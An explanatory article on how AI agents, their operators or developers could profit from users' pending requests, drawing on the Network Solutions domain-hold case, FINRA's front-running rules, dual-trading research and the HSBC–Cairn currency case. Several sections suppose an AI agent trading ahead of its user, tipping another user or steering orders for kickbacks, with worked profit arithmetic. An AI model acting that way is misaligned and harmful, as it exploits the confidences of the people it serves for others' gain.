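# AI Agents and Profit from Their Users' Pending Requests

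## How a pending request becomes worth money

An AI agent is software that carries out instructions given in ordinary language through a series of actions, such as searching the web, filling in forms and placing orders. A user who asks an agent to buy shares or book a flight reveals the plan before the agent carries it out. The instruction is a pending request from the moment the user gives it, or is visibly about to give it, until the agent completes it. Other people can sometimes make money from knowing about it. The best-known way is front-running, which means using private knowledge of someone's pending order to trade ahead of it and gain from the price move it will cause. Stockbrokers, banks and internet companies faced this problem long before AI agents existed, and most of the evidence about it comes from them.

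### The Network Solutions case

A domain name, the address of a website, goes to whoever registers it first. People usually check whether a name is available by searching for it on the site of a registrar, a company that sells registrations. In January 2008 Network Solutions, a large US registrar, was registering for itself the names that visitors had searched for but not bought. It held each name for four days, during which people could buy it only from Network Solutions. The Register's *Network Solutions games net domain biz* (2008) described a test by a reader, who searched for an invented name, left without buying it, and minutes later found Network Solutions listed as its owner. The company's spokeswoman told Domain Name Wire, a trade news site, that it had been holding names as a test for some weeks.

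The holds cost almost nothing because ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, let registrars cancel a new registration within five days and recover the fee. The rule existed to undo accidental registrations, but speculators known as domain tasters were already using it to register names in bulk, put advertisements on them, and return the ones that drew too little traffic. According to ICANN's *Proposals to Address Domain Tasting and Compliance Report* (2008), registrars were registering and deleting tens of millions of names a month in this way.

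Network Solutions presented the holds as protection against these tasters. Jonathon Nevett, its vice president of policy, said that tasters bought search data from internet service providers and registries (which keep the master lists of names), then registered the names people had looked up. A four-day hold gave the customer time to come back. Nevett added that the company earned nothing from traffic to the names it held.

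This defence was partly right, because a taster who wanted a held name would have had to pay the retail price and forgo the free trial. But The Register pointed out that a speculator could buy the name from Network Solutions as easily as the customer who had searched for it. The hold completely shut out only rival registrars. Domain Name Wire's *Where Network Solutions Went Wrong* (2008) also disputed the claim about earnings, because the company was placing a full-page advertisement for itself on each held name. Out-Law News' *Network Solutions plans to reserve domain names for individual searchers* reported that within about a week the company had scaled back the policy and was working on a way to hold a name for the individual searcher. That would have stopped speculators from buying held names, but the customer could still have bought the name only from Network Solutions.

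It is hard to say how common domain name front-running was. ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee asked the public for cases and received 120 claims, but ICANN's *Report on Domain Name Front Running* (2008) found none of them provable. The committee attributed 37 per cent to ordinary domain tasting and 25 per cent to competition for popular names. It did not examine the Network Solutions holds, which became public as it was finishing, but it stated a principle that covers them. It wrote that a registrar is the client's agent or broker, and that clients expect an agent not to use their information for its own gain at their expense.

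Chris McElroy, a customer, sued Network Solutions in February 2008. According to Courthouse News' *Class Action Challenges System Of Registering 'Net Domain Names*, he had searched for a name on the company's site, which offered it at $34.99 a year. He then tried GoDaddy, which charged $9.99, but the name was no longer available, so he went back and paid the higher price. His complaint alleged fraudulent concealment and unjust enrichment, and asked the court to make the company hand over its gains. CircleID's *The Front Running Class Action Suit* doubted that the damages would justify a lawsuit, since the price gap was only about $25 a name and Network Solutions had added about 55,000 names in the latest month on record. If a quarter of those buyers had overpaid because of a hold, they would have overpaid by roughly $344,000 a month in total. Network Solutions settled in April 2009 for cash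 and coupons, according to Domain Name Wire's *Archives for April 2009*.

In January 2008 ICANN's board backed a fee on names deleted during the refund period, and in June Network Solutions publicly supported a charge of 20 cents. Writing for the company in *It's Time to End Domain Name Front Running*, Bellamkonda said it would "feel safe in discontinuing its service" once ICANN adopted the fee. Domain Name Wire gave a less flattering reason, that the holds would no longer be profitable. The arithmetic supports that explanation. At $34.99 a sale, and ignoring the wholesale cost of the name, a 20-cent hold breaks even if about one in 175 captures a sale that a rival would have made. ICANN had counted some 5.4 billion queries about .com and .net names in July 2007 and 3.3 million completed registrations, or about 1,600 queries per registration, though automated queries must account for many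 of them. The fee took effect in July 2008 for registrars that deleted more than a small share of their new names, and ICANN later noted a significant fall in deletions.

### Orders and the prices they move

Network Solutions gained by controlling where a customer could buy. In a financial market, knowing about a request is also useful because the request itself will change the price.

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of something, either at the best price the market offers or at a price no worse than a stated limit. A broker carries out orders on a customer's behalf, usually for a commission. A dealer trades with the customer directly, using its own money and stock of shares or currency, and earns the difference between its buying and selling prices. A market maker is a dealer that continuously quotes both a buying and a selling price, so others can trade at any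 moment. One firm often acts as broker in some trades and dealer in others, which is a common source of trouble.

Price impact is the change in price that an order causes. A limited number of shares are on offer at the lowest price, so a large buyer uses these up and has to pay more for the rest. Other traders who notice the buying may also raise their prices, guessing that the buyer knows something they don't or will buy more.

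Suppose a user asks an agent to buy 50,000 shares trading at $20.00, and an order of this size raises the price by 10 cents. If the price rises evenly as the order fills, the user pays an average of $20.05 a share, or $1,002,500 in all. Now suppose the agent first buys 5,000 shares for itself, which raises the price by 1 cent. The user's purchase then starts at $20.01 and ends at $20.11. Each share costs the user a cent more, or about $500 extra in total. If the agent bought its shares at $20.00 and sells them at the $20.11 peak, it makes 11 cents on each, or about $550.

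The $550 is slightly too high, because the agent's own trades move the price too. The agent buys at an average of $20.005, and its sale pushes the price back down by a cent, so it sells at an average of $20.105. It gains 10 cents a share, or $500, which is exactly what the user lost. If each share bought or sold moves the price by a fixed amount *k*, the agent trades *a* shares and the user buys *Q*, then the gain and the loss always both equal *k* × *a* × *Q*. Here *k* is $0.000002, *a* is 5,000 and *Q* is 50,000. In this simple model, the agent's whole gain comes from its user. Real markets are less regular, and trading costs would reduce the profit.

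The user would struggle to notice the extra $500, which is about 0.05 per cent of the purchase. Share prices move by a cent all the time for unrelated reasons, so a user who saw only the final average price of $20.06 could not tell whether the agent had traded first.

### Why an AI agent sees requests early

A conventional broker usually learns of a trade when the customer places the order. An AI agent may learn of it much sooner, because people use the same system to think through a decision and to act on it. A user might spend an evening asking an agent about a company, mention having a million dollars to invest and being willing to pay up to $20.15 a share, and place the order only the next morning. An agent with access to the user's email or calendar might infer the plan before the user mentions it. The agent also decides how to divide the task into steps and when to take each one, so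 it knows the timing of the trade as well as its size. ICANN's *SSAC Advisory on Domain Name Front Running* (2007) warned that even checking whether a domain name is available, which reveals much less than a conversation with an agent, can disclose someone's interest in the name or the value they place on it.

### Ways to profit

Trading ahead, as in the share example, works whenever the request will move a price or use up something scarce. The agent can do this alone and keep its position small enough to escape attention.

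An agent, or the firm behind it, can also take the other side of the user's trade. Suppose the operator is a dealer and knows that the user will pay up to $20.15 a share. It could buy the 50,000 shares in the market at an average of $20.05, sell them to the user at $20.15, and keep $5,000. That is ten times the profit from trading ahead, and the operator can make it by knowing the user's limit, without predicting the market. Dealers legitimately earn a margin for the risk they take when they fill orders, but it is a problem when a dealer sets that margin using information the user gave to an adviser.

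Someone who would rather not trade on a pending request can pass the information on. A hedge fund might pay to learn that a large purchase is coming, and the user would bear the same cost as if the agent had bought the shares itself. The information can also be given in return for goodwill or a favour. An ICANN committee listed many parties that could observe a domain search, including the makers of browser add-ons, lookup websites, registrars and registries, and noted that several of them could use the data or sell it. The committee had no proof that any of them did so.

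The remaining method is to interfere with the request itself, without passing on the information. An agent can delay an order until another trade has gone through, or steer it to a seller that pays for the business. If a trading venue charges the user a fifth of a cent more per share and gives half of that to the agent's operator, the user loses $100 on 50,000 shares and the operator gains $50. Network Solutions steered its customers by removing the alternatives. Customers who would have bought from it anyway lost nothing, so the harm was uneven and hard to add up.

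### Who can profit

In the domain case, the registrar ran the search tool and kept the proceeds. With an AI agent, any of several parties could gain.

Some agents control their own wallet, an account from which software can send and receive funds, usually in cryptocurrency. Such an agent could trade ahead of a user without any employee deciding that it should. For example, someone might have told it to increase the balance without ruling out this method. The profit would ordinarily belong in law to a person or company, even if they did not know how the agent had made it.

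The operator, the business that deploys the agent to users, is the closest counterpart to Network Solutions. It writes the agent's instructions, chooses where orders go and often also runs a trading or sales business. Examples include a brokerage or travel site that offers an agent to its customers. The developer, the company that trained the underlying model, usually deals less directly with users but may see more requests. If many operators build on the same model and their conversations pass through the developer's servers, the developer could in principle watch demand building across all of them. It could also train the model to favour its own products. Contracts and privacy settings may prevent some of this.

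Another user can also benefit from a pending request, even if no firm is dishonest. An agent might serve two customers and remember what both have told it. One plans to buy 50,000 shares this afternoon, and the other asks for the best moment to buy the same stock. If the agent advises the second customer to buy before lunch, its advice helps that customer but disadvantages the first. An agent could do this without seeking profit, just by trying to help whoever it is talking to.

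### Private knowledge and public data

Trading on a good guess is not front-running. Suppose a trader sees from public records that a user has bought 10,000 shares in small, regular lots, concludes that more purchases are coming, and buys. This may cost the user as much as a disloyal agent's trading would. But the trader used public data and risked being wrong, and the user had never confided in the trader. The agent in the share example knew the size of the order because the user had told it. Customers confide in brokers in the same way, which is why FINRA, which oversees US brokers, restricts their trading ahead of customers.

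A workable test is whether someone who had never received the request could have made the same trade for the same reasons. An agent that reads public data but needs a user's message to make sense of it fails that test. Some cases are harder to classify. The search data that domain tasters allegedly bought was neither public nor entrusted to them, and on the Ethereum blockchain, programs that make sandwich trades, buying just before a user's purchase and selling just after it, often use pending transactions that anyone can view. Users may also have formally agreed to the collection of their searches without reading the terms, because ICANN noted that a browser add-on's licence might disclose it. ICANN's contracts with registrars did not expressly forbid registrars to use or sell the data.

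Even where it is clear what counts as misusing a request, it can be difficult to show that someone did it. Two people can, by coincidence, want the same domain name in the same week or buy the same stock in the same minute. ICANN could not study 19 per cent of the claims it received because the claimants could not supply basic facts, such as which service they had used or when. It advised anyone with a strong interest in a name to record the method, date and time of every search.

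## The US rules against trading ahead of customers

Two US rules directly govern what a broker may do while a customer's order is pending. One bars brokers from profiting from the price move that a customer's large order will cause. The other applies to share orders of any size and bars a broker from taking a trade that its customer was waiting for. Both rules bind brokerage firms and the people who work for them.

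### Rule 5270 and large orders

FINRA's *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions* forbids a firm or its staff from placing an order while they have "material, non-public market information concerning an imminent block transaction". Information is material if a reasonable investor would care about it. A block transaction is generally a trade of 10,000 shares or more, but a smaller one can count. An order filled in small pieces still counts as a block if the whole order may move the market. The user who wanted 50,000 shares therefore has a block order, even if the agent buys them in 25 lots of 2,000.

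A transaction can be imminent before every detail is settled. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-52*, which explains the rule, the duty not to trade may begin before the customer has chosen a broker, depending on how much the broker knows about the security and the order's size, direction and timing. An investor who asks three brokers to bid for a large sale may therefore restrict all three from trading ahead of it, including the two that lose the business.

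The ban also covers related financial instruments, which are options, derivatives and other contracts whose value depends closely on the security. A broker who knows that a customer is about to buy a block of shares cannot buy options that will gain when the shares rise. Likewise, a broker who knows about a large options order cannot trade in the shares. The 1987 version of the rule focused on this kind of trading between markets. The current version, in force since September 2013, is the first to explicitly cover trading in the same security as the customer.

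The ban covers accounts in which the firm or its staff have an interest, accounts they manage at their own discretion, and accounts of customers or affiliates they have given the information to. A broker who tips off a client has broken the rule even if the broker never trades personally.

The restriction ends when the information becomes public, which happens only once the entire block has traded and the trades have been publicly reported. It can also end when the information becomes stale. The factors FINRA lists as relevant are the time that has passed, later trading in the security and a significant change in market conditions. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, wanted the restriction to end as soon as the customer's order was complete, because a dealer who has just bought a block from a customer needs to hedge the risk. FINRA agreed only for instruments whose trades are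 not publicly reported. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves FINRA's rules, described both positions in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2012).

### What the broker may still do

A large firm trades all day for many customers, and a complete ban would stop much of its business whenever one of them placed a block order. Rule 5270 therefore permits trades that the firm can show were unrelated to the information, such as those that fill an earlier customer's order or correct a genuine error. The firm might also have an information barrier, meaning controls that keep one trading desk from seeing another's orders, but the barrier has to work in practice. *Broker Dealer Fined for Disclosing Non-Public Information to Buy-Side Investors* reports that the SEC fined a firm that had told investors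 about coming block sales, after finding that the firm had failed to enforce its own barriers.

An automated system can serve as a barrier if it handles orders without the firm's traders knowing about them. But FINRA does not let someone who entered an order into the system, or who can look up the orders in it, use the automation to justify trading the same security.

A firm may also trade to fill the customer's order. For example, a dealer that agrees to sell a customer 50,000 shares at the closing price may need to buy shares during the afternoon, which could raise the price the customer pays. Under Rule 5270, the firm must minimize any harm to the customer's order, must not put its own financial interests ahead of the customer's, and must obtain the customer's consent. Currency dealers call trading before an expected order pre-hedging, and it was the central issue in HSBC's handling of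 a $3.5 billion order for Cairn Energy.

In a negative consent letter, a firm tells the customer how it will handle their orders, including that it may trade ahead of them or alongside them. If the customer does not object, the firm may treat the silence as consent and rely on the letter for all later orders. FINRA's guidance from 2005 had required affirmative written consent. The newer method is cheaper for firms, but they cannot tell whether a silent customer read the letter and agreed or threw it away. This matters less than it might because the firm's duties to limit harm and put the customer first still apply after consent.

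A broader exception covers trading that follows the rules of a national securities exchange, if at least part of the trading takes place on that exchange. The SEC reasoned that a firm relying on an exchange's rules should not break FINRA's by accident. An association of lawyers who represent investors supported Rule 5270 but worried that firms would use the exceptions as loopholes. FINRA replied that it would examine firms for compliance.

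According to a note to the rule, front-running orders too small to be blocks, or misusing knowledge of them, may also violate other FINRA rules or federal securities law. Those other rules include Rule 2010, which requires firms to observe just and equitable principles of trade.

### Rule 5320 and the waiting customer

FINRA's *5320. Prohibition Against Trading Ahead of Customer Orders*, which traders call the Manning rule, covers customers' share orders that a firm has accepted but not yet filled. While a customer is waiting to buy, the firm may not buy the shares for itself at a price the customer would have accepted, unless it immediately fills the customer's order, up to the number of shares it bought, at the same price or better. The same applies to selling.

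Suppose a customer has asked to buy 1,000 shares at no more than $20.00. This is the highest bid in the market, and the cheapest shares on offer cost $20.02, so the customer has to wait. A seller then appears, and the broker buys 600 shares for itself at $20.00. The broker must immediately provide the customer with 600 shares at $20.00 or less, and the other 400 remain on order. Without the rule, the broker could keep the shares and, if the price later rose to $20.30, make $180 on a purchase that the customer had been first in line for. A rule about price impact would not cover this case, because the broker could profit without moving the price.

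The broker can avoid the obligation by paying more than the customer's limit. For shares listed on US exchanges, the difference must be at least a cent when the limit is $1.00 or more. If the limit is $20.00, a broker who buys at $20.005 must still fill the customer's order, but one who buys at $20.01 need not. The extra cent costs only $6 on 600 shares, so the rule does little to deter a broker who has good reason to expect the price to rise.

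Large orders don't get even this protection by default. If an order is for at least 10,000 shares and worth at least $100,000, or comes from an institutional account, the firm may trade at prices that would satisfy it. To do so, the firm must have disclosed the practice when the customer opened the account and every year since, and must have offered the customer the chance to opt in to the rule's protection. Credit Suisse's *Customer Notices FINRA Rule 5320* informed clients of this exemption. The user buying 50,000 shares at $20.00 would have to opt in to get the rule's protection, though Rule 5270 would still apply to the order.

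Rule 5320 also has a no-knowledge exception for desks behind an effective information barrier. Another exception covers a firm that buys shares in its own name only to pass them on to a customer. The firm must have received the customer's order before buying the shares, and the customer must pay the same price as the firm, apart from a disclosed type of charge such as a commission or markup. The firm has 60 seconds to allocate the shares.

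### A broker who tipped two customers

A case decided under Rule 5270's clause on tipping involved a broker who gave favoured customers advance notice of block trades. According to *Trading Market Fraud*, a post by Lufrano, a lawyer who represents investors, the broker tipped two institutional customers from February 2018 to November 2023. They placed 111 orders in the same securities before the blocks were complete, and the broker earned $127,549 in commissions on these orders, or about $1,150 each.

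FINRA found that 35 of the 111 trades worsened the price for customers whose blocks were pending, costing eleven institutions about $71,000 in total. It identified no such loss in the other 76 trades, but the broker had still traded on confidential information. *FINRA Suspends Broker for Sharing Block Trade Information* reported that the broker accepted an 18-month suspension and a $7,500 fine, and agreed to hand over all $127,549 in commissions with interest. Taking all the commissions, including those from trades with no identified loss, resembles the fiduciary rule against profit that English judges applied in *Boardman v Phipps*.

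The firm repaid the customers who had lost money. It had dismissed the broker during an internal review of the conduct, but by then the tipping had lasted almost six years. Repaying a gain removes the reason for misconduct only if the person expects to be caught. The fine added about 6 per cent to the sum, so most of the deterrent must have come from the suspension and the loss of the job.

### Could customers gain from a broker's profit?

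The case for these rules depends on the assumption that customers lose when their brokers profit from knowing their orders. Economists tested that assumption mainly on futures exchanges, where a floor trader could fill customers' orders and trade for a personal account on the same day. This practice, called dual trading, includes front-running but also much legitimate trading.

Dual trading was common. *Comment to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission on Proposed Regulation 155.5* (1990), by economists at the Federal Trade Commission, used data from ten exchanges over 15 days in late 1988. About 39 per cent of floor traders did some dual trading, and these traders handled 48 per cent of all volume. But most concentrated on one role, and only 12 per cent did more than a tenth of their trading in their secondary role.

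The economists described the conflict of interest, but also two possible benefits. If floor traders can also trade for themselves, more people may come to the floor, which makes it easier to find a buyer or seller. Traders with their own money at stake may also become more skilled and so fill customers' orders better.

Lower commissions are another possible benefit. If competition is strong enough, a broker who profits from customers' information will cut commissions to win more customers until the cuts use up the profit. For example, if a broker earns $500 by trading ahead of each of two of its ten customers, competition forces it to return the $1,000 as a $100 discount to every customer. The two customers whose orders it exploited are then $400 worse off, and the other eight are $100 better off.

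The model in *Dual Trading in Futures Markets* (Fishman and Longstaff, 1992) shows a similar division between customers. Dual trading raises expected profits for customers who are unlikely to have special information about prices and lowers them for customers who are likely to have it. *Estimating the Adverse Selection and Fixed Costs of Trading* attributes the broker's profits in this model to the ability to tell which customers are trading on information. The broker copies those customers' trades and so takes part of the value of their information. Even if the broker returned all of this profit through lower commissions, some of it would go to customers whose trades were not copied.

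Whether dual trading also harms the wider market depends on the model. Locke, Sarkar and Wu (1998), in *Market Liquidity and Trader Welfare in Multiple Dealer Markets*, measured the harm by market depth, the order size needed to move the price by a given amount. (Depth is the inverse of *k* in the share example.) Some customers in their model are hedgers, who trade to reduce a risk rather than on information. A dual trader takes the other side of half of the hedgers' orders, so fewer uninformed orders reach the market maker. The market maker then has more reason to suspect that any given order is informed and moves the price further in response, which halves depth. But a skilled dual trader also attracts *α* times as many hedgers as an ordinary broker, which multiplies depth by √*α*. If each hedger trades the same amount as before, the two effects cancel when √*α*/2 = 1, or *α* = 4. If hedgers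 also respond to better service by trading more, a smaller *α* is enough to offset the loss of depth.

In some models, the victim of front-running can gain, unlike in the simple share example, where the front-runner's gain always equalled the user's loss. *Are Large Traders Harmed by Front-running HFTs?* (2022) considers a high-frequency trader, a firm with very fast computers, that detects a large order before it arrives. The firm buys first and sells when the large trader buys. The large trader can benefit if enough other fast traders are buying and selling for unrelated reasons. This is probably because their trading hides the early purchase, so it barely moves the price, and the later sale supplies shares just when the large trader needs them. With too little of this trading, the large trader benefits only if the front-runner's prediction is inaccurate enough, and an agent that has received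 the order itself has little need to predict.

### What happened when an exchange restricted dual trading

In June 1987 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange restricted dual trading in futures on the S&P 500 share index. Under its top-step rule, a trader who filled an order from the top step of the pit could not trade those futures for their own account for the rest of the day. The top step probably gave the best view of incoming orders.

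Sarkar and Wu (2000), in *Conflict of Interest and Execution Quality of Futures Floor Traders*, used regulators' records that identified each trader and separated personal trades from customers' trades. They compared average prices within each half-hour for about 1.3 million S&P 500 trades from the seven weeks before the rule. The most active dual traders got prices about $22 per contract better for themselves than for their customers, which was slightly less than the smallest possible price change of about $25. Their customers also did worse than the customers of brokers who never traded for themselves. The gap persisted after the researchers allowed for trade size, volume and volatility.

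Part of that $22 was ordinary pay for market making. But the dual traders also earned about $8.50 more per contract than people who traded only for themselves, which market making could not explain. A customer's purchase raised the probability that the broker was buying too by 4 per cent, and by a further 10 per cent if the customer's order was large. These customers predicted price movements no better than chance, which suggests the brokers were not copying well-informed customers. Sarkar and Wu could not rule out that brokers front-ran large orders, or gave themselves the better price after filling two orders together.

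By 1991, with the top-step rule in force, the $22 gap had shrunk to about $5 and was no longer statistically significant. Customers of dual traders did as well as other customers. This is good evidence that separating brokers from order information helps, though the rule may not be the only cause. An undercover FBI investigation of the Chicago pits became public in 1989 and could also have changed how brokers behaved. In Japanese yen futures, where there was less trading to exploit, pay for market making explained all of the dual traders' advantage even without a restriction.

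The restrictions may also have hurt some customers. Locke and colleagues compared trading before and after the top-step rule, and before and after a 1991 restriction on dual trading in yen futures. Neither restriction significantly changed market depth or the average gap between buying and selling prices. But some of the most skilled dual traders stopped serving customers and traded only for themselves. Their customers had paid less to trade before the restrictions than customers in general paid afterwards. The total loss was probably small, since these traders had handled few customer orders.

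Other studies favour dual traders. Fishman and Longstaff found that customers of dual-trading brokers did better than customers of other brokers. *An Examination of Own Account Trading by Dual Traders in Futures Markets* used detailed regulatory records and found no sign that dual traders timed their own trades around their customers' orders. The evidence does not support the view that every broker who trades personally cheats customers, and it better supports rules such as FINRA's, which target the use of order information and allow other trading.

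### Leaks from distressed sales

The best evidence on whether brokers pass information to other clients comes from the stock market. In *Brokers and order flow leakage*, Franzoni, Barbon and colleagues (2019) used records of individual trades to find funds that had to sell large portfolios quickly, which temporarily pushed share prices down. They then identified the brokers handling these sales and looked at what the brokers' other clients did.

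Those clients were more likely to trade against the distressed fund than to buy from it. The strategy earned about 25 basis points over ten days, or $25,000 on a $10 million position, and raised the fund's selling costs by 40 per cent. *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage*, an earlier working paper by Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues, gave a higher estimate of at least 50 basis points. It described how the brokers' best clients sold the same shares when the liquidation began, then bought them back once prices started to recover.

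The researchers inferred the leaks from trading patterns and did not observe anyone passing on a tip. Clients might have worked out some of the sales on their own. BloombergQuint's *Broker Leaks and Bitcoin Biases* mentions press reports and trading algorithms as other ways to discover that a fund has more to sell. Still, a broker has a clear motive to help its best clients, as the $127,549 in the tipping case illustrates, and the customer who bears the loss may never trade through that broker again.

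### An AI agent with two users

Suppose a brokerage runs the agent from earlier that serves two customers, Ana and Ben. At 10 a.m., Ana instructs it to buy 50,000 shares that afternoon. Ben also has an account with the brokerage. Neither the brokerage nor the agent holds any of the shares. Because the brokerage deployed the agent, it would presumably be responsible for the agent's orders under FINRA's rules. Those rules might not cover an operator that is not a registered broker, though other laws could apply.

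If Ben has let the agent choose his investments, and it buys the same shares for him at 11 a.m., Rule 5270 applies because the firm has discretion over his account. The brokerage would have to show that the purchase was unrelated to Ana's order. This would be easy if Ben had scheduled his purchases a month before, but difficult if the agent had chosen the shares that morning with both users' instructions in its memory.

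If Ben makes his own decisions but asks the agent when to buy, and it recommends buying before lunch, the answer looks like a tip, because it gives Ben the benefit of the information about Ana's order. The brokerage could argue that the clause on customers' accounts covers only customers who have received the information, and that Ben received advice without learning of the order. Even if the clause did not apply, Rule 2010 could apply to the advice. If Ben orders shares without any prompting, the agent can place the order, provided it does not use what it knows about Ana to choose when.

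Ana can authorise trades that help to fill her order, but buying for Ben does not, so her consent would not be enough to allow it. Rule 5320 would not protect her either, because it restricts only trades for the firm's own account.

The brokerage could try to build an information barrier by running a separate session of the agent for each user, with no shared memory. FINRA's guidance on automated systems suggests that the barrier would have to be strict, because it disqualifies anyone who has "the ability to access information in the system", whether or not that person looks. By the same standard, a session that could open Ana's file should not choose trades for Ben in the same shares.

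These rules cover small orders less clearly. If 200 users each ask the agent for 100 shares, no single order is close to a block, and front-running one of them would earn almost nothing. Together the orders total 20,000 shares, enough to raise the price by 4 cents in the earlier example. Rule 5270 covers a block that has been split into pieces, but it has no provision for adding up orders from unconnected customers. A firm that traded ahead of all 200 orders would fall under the note on smaller orders, which states only that such conduct "may violate" other rules.

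## HSBC and Cairn Energy's $3.5 billion currency order

FINRA's block rule lets a firm trade before a customer's order if the trading helps to fill it. Currency dealers rely on the same reasoning. In December 2011, HSBC traders bought pounds ahead of a £2.25 billion order from Cairn Energy, an oil and gas company. US prosecutors treated the purchases as front-running. Mark Johnson, HSBC's global head of currency trading, served two years in prison before the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled that his conviction could not stand. The court set out the facts in two opinions, *United States v. Johnson* (Lohier, 2019) and *Johnson v. United States* (Calabresi, 2025). The two accounts differ in places, and the 2019 opinion had to read the evidence in the prosecution's favour.

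### What Cairn asked for

Cairn was selling a majority stake in its Indian subsidiary and wanted to pay most of the proceeds to its shareholders in pounds. It had never made a currency trade of that size, so it hired the investment bank Rothschild to advise it. In October 2011 Cairn asked nine banks for proposals. Each signed an agreement to use Cairn's confidential information only to analyse the proposed trade and help Cairn choose a bank.

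HSBC offered to act as Cairn's agent, buying pounds at the best price it could find in return for a commission. It also offered a full-risk transfer, in which it would promise a rate at once and bear the cost if the pound rose before it had bought enough. But it recommended a fixing trade, in which the bank sells at a benchmark rate that nobody yet knows. The benchmark was the WM/Reuters fix, an average of trades made from 30 seconds before each hour to 30 seconds after it. A bank usually charges no fee for a fixing trade and tries to profit by buying the currency for less than the fix. With a fixing trade, Cairn could show its shareholders that it had paid the published market rate.

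François Jarrosson, the Rothschild partner advising Cairn, called Johnson to ask how this would work. Johnson told him that with two hours' notice HSBC could buy the pounds quietly, but that with 30 minutes it would "cause a lot of noise". Jarrosson asked whether HSBC would share any large profit, and Johnson said it would not. He said that banks offering a discount on the fix intended to "ramp" it, or push the rate up by buying aggressively beforehand, to recover the discount. Jarrosson then recommended HSBC.

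The contract let Cairn choose between a fixing trade, with about two hours' notice, and a full-risk transfer at the market rate plus at most 100 pips, or one cent. HSBC would sell as a principal, this market's term for a dealer. The parties agreed that neither was the other's adviser or fiduciary (someone legally required to put another's interests first).

### Why a dealer buys before the fix

Suppose a pound costs $1.5600 and a client orders £100 million at the 3 p.m. fix, which is the average rate during the final minute. Each £10 million purchased raises the rate by 2 pips if bought quickly and by half a pip if bought slowly.

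| How the dealer buys | Fix | Client pays | Dealer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All £100 million in the final minute | $1.5610 | $156.10 million | None |
| £80 million slowly over two hours, the rest in the final minute | $1.5606 | $156.06 million | $32,000 |
| £80 million in a hurry just before the final minute, then the rest | $1.5618 | $156.18 million | $80,000 |

A dealer who waits for the final minute breaks even at best. If it is still £50 million short when the minute ends, each further pip the pound rises costs it $5,000. Buying slowly beforehand avoids this loss and saves the client $40,000, because the market absorbs the order more easily. The dealer takes a risk in return for its profit. If bad news at 2.30 p.m. lowers the pound by 20 pips, the dealer loses $160,000 on the £80 million it already holds.

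Hurried buying just before the fix costs the client $80,000 more than waiting would, and the dealer keeps all of it. The dealer buys the same £80 million early in both cases, so no one can tell from that amount whether the client gained or lost. The result depends on how much slow buying moves the price. If it moved the price as much as fast buying does, any early purchase would hurt the client.

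A dealer can also buy more than the client needs and sell the surplus at the peak. Calabresi called this "trading ahead", but noted that it can be hard to distinguish from ordinary preparation, because a dealer may not know exactly how much it needs until the fix appears.

### The afternoon of 7 December 2011

At 1.56 p.m. Cairn ordered £1.2 billion at the 3 p.m. fix, and at 2.28 p.m. it raised the order to about £2.25 billion. HSBC therefore had about an hour's notice of the first part and 32 minutes' of the rest, instead of the two hours in the contract. This partly supports Johnson, because he had warned Jarrosson about short notice.

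But Johnson had already bought pounds for HSBC's own account after the parties signed the contract. On the day of the order, before Cairn placed it, he messaged a trader in London that he had left his watch in a hotel, which prosecutors argued was code for buying pounds. The trader and several colleagues began buying soon afterwards. They used many of these pounds to fill Cairn's order and sold the rest just after 3 p.m., when the price peaked for the day.

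Frank Cahill, another London trader, was responsible for filling the order. He alternated between pausing and buying aggressively, which included bidding above sellers' asking prices. He traded fixing orders this way almost every day and did not know what Johnson had told Jarrosson. Lohier concluded that Johnson had directed Cahill to ramp the fix, while Calabresi recorded Cahill's testimony that Johnson gave him no direct instruction.

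At 2.54 p.m. HSBC still had £1.2 billion to buy. Johnson told Stuart Scott, who was supervising Cahill, that Cairn would "squeal" if the rate went above 1.5730. The rate had been about 1.5630 when Cairn called, so 1.5730 was what Cairn would have paid for a full-risk transfer with the maximum charge. Prosecutors said Johnson was working out how far HSBC could push the price before Cairn complained. Johnson said he was warning Scott not to push it too far. Cahill bought the remaining £1.2 billion in six minutes, and the fix was 1.57185, the highest rate of the day.

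Cairn's treasurer asked why the pound had jumped. Scott suggested that the Russian central bank was responsible, and Johnson added that the Russians were "always selling dollars". The next day Johnson told a colleague, "we said the usual, Russian names, other central banks". HSBC gave Cairn a discount of 2.5 pips, worth about $560,000, and kept a profit of around $7 million, or 0.2 per cent of the transaction.

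Even after the discount, Cairn paid about $19 million more than it would have at 1.5630, though it could not have bought £2.25 billion at that rate because any purchase of that size would have raised the price. It paid about $3 million less than the most a full-risk transfer could have cost. Neither comparison isolates the cost of HSBC's methods, because that would require knowing where the fix would have been if HSBC had bought as quietly as Johnson had described.

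### Two theories of fraud

In 2016, prosecutors charged Johnson with wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Wire fraud is the use of electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. The law firm Morvillo Abramowitz (2025) described the core of the prosecution's case as an alleged front-running scheme. But front-running was not itself the charge, and prosecutors gave the jury two theories of why Johnson's conduct was fraud.

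The misappropriation theory, the one closest to the ordinary meaning of front-running, was that Johnson had wrongly used Cairn's information. The jury had to find that he had a relationship of trust and confidence with Cairn, that Cairn gave him confidential information as part of that relationship, that he secretly used it for his own benefit in a way that did or could harm Cairn, and that he intended to defraud.

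The right-to-control theory treated control over one's own assets as a kind of property, so a person could commit fraud by withholding potentially valuable economic information, even without intending harm (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Johnson had led Cairn to believe that HSBC would not ramp the fix, and prosecutors argued that HSBC then deliberately ramped it. The theory applied to what Johnson had told Cairn whether or not HSBC was Cairn's fiduciary.

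In 2017 the jury convicted Johnson of conspiracy and eight counts of wire fraud, without specifying which theory it had accepted. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison and fined him $300,000.

The Second Circuit upheld the conviction in 2019 on the right-to-control theory alone. Johnson argued that HSBC had delivered the pounds at the fix, as the contract required, and that a full-risk transfer would have cost Cairn more. Lohier replied that fraud does not require a breach of contract, and that a lie can influence a decision even if the victim ends up no worse off. He accepted that Johnson had disclosed that HSBC would buy before the fix. He said the deception was in how HSBC would buy and in the story about the Russian central bank, which could have discouraged Cairn from taking legal action. Lohier wrote that "Johnson was not convicted of frontrunning", and declined to decide whether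 front-running was lawful in the currency market in 2011.

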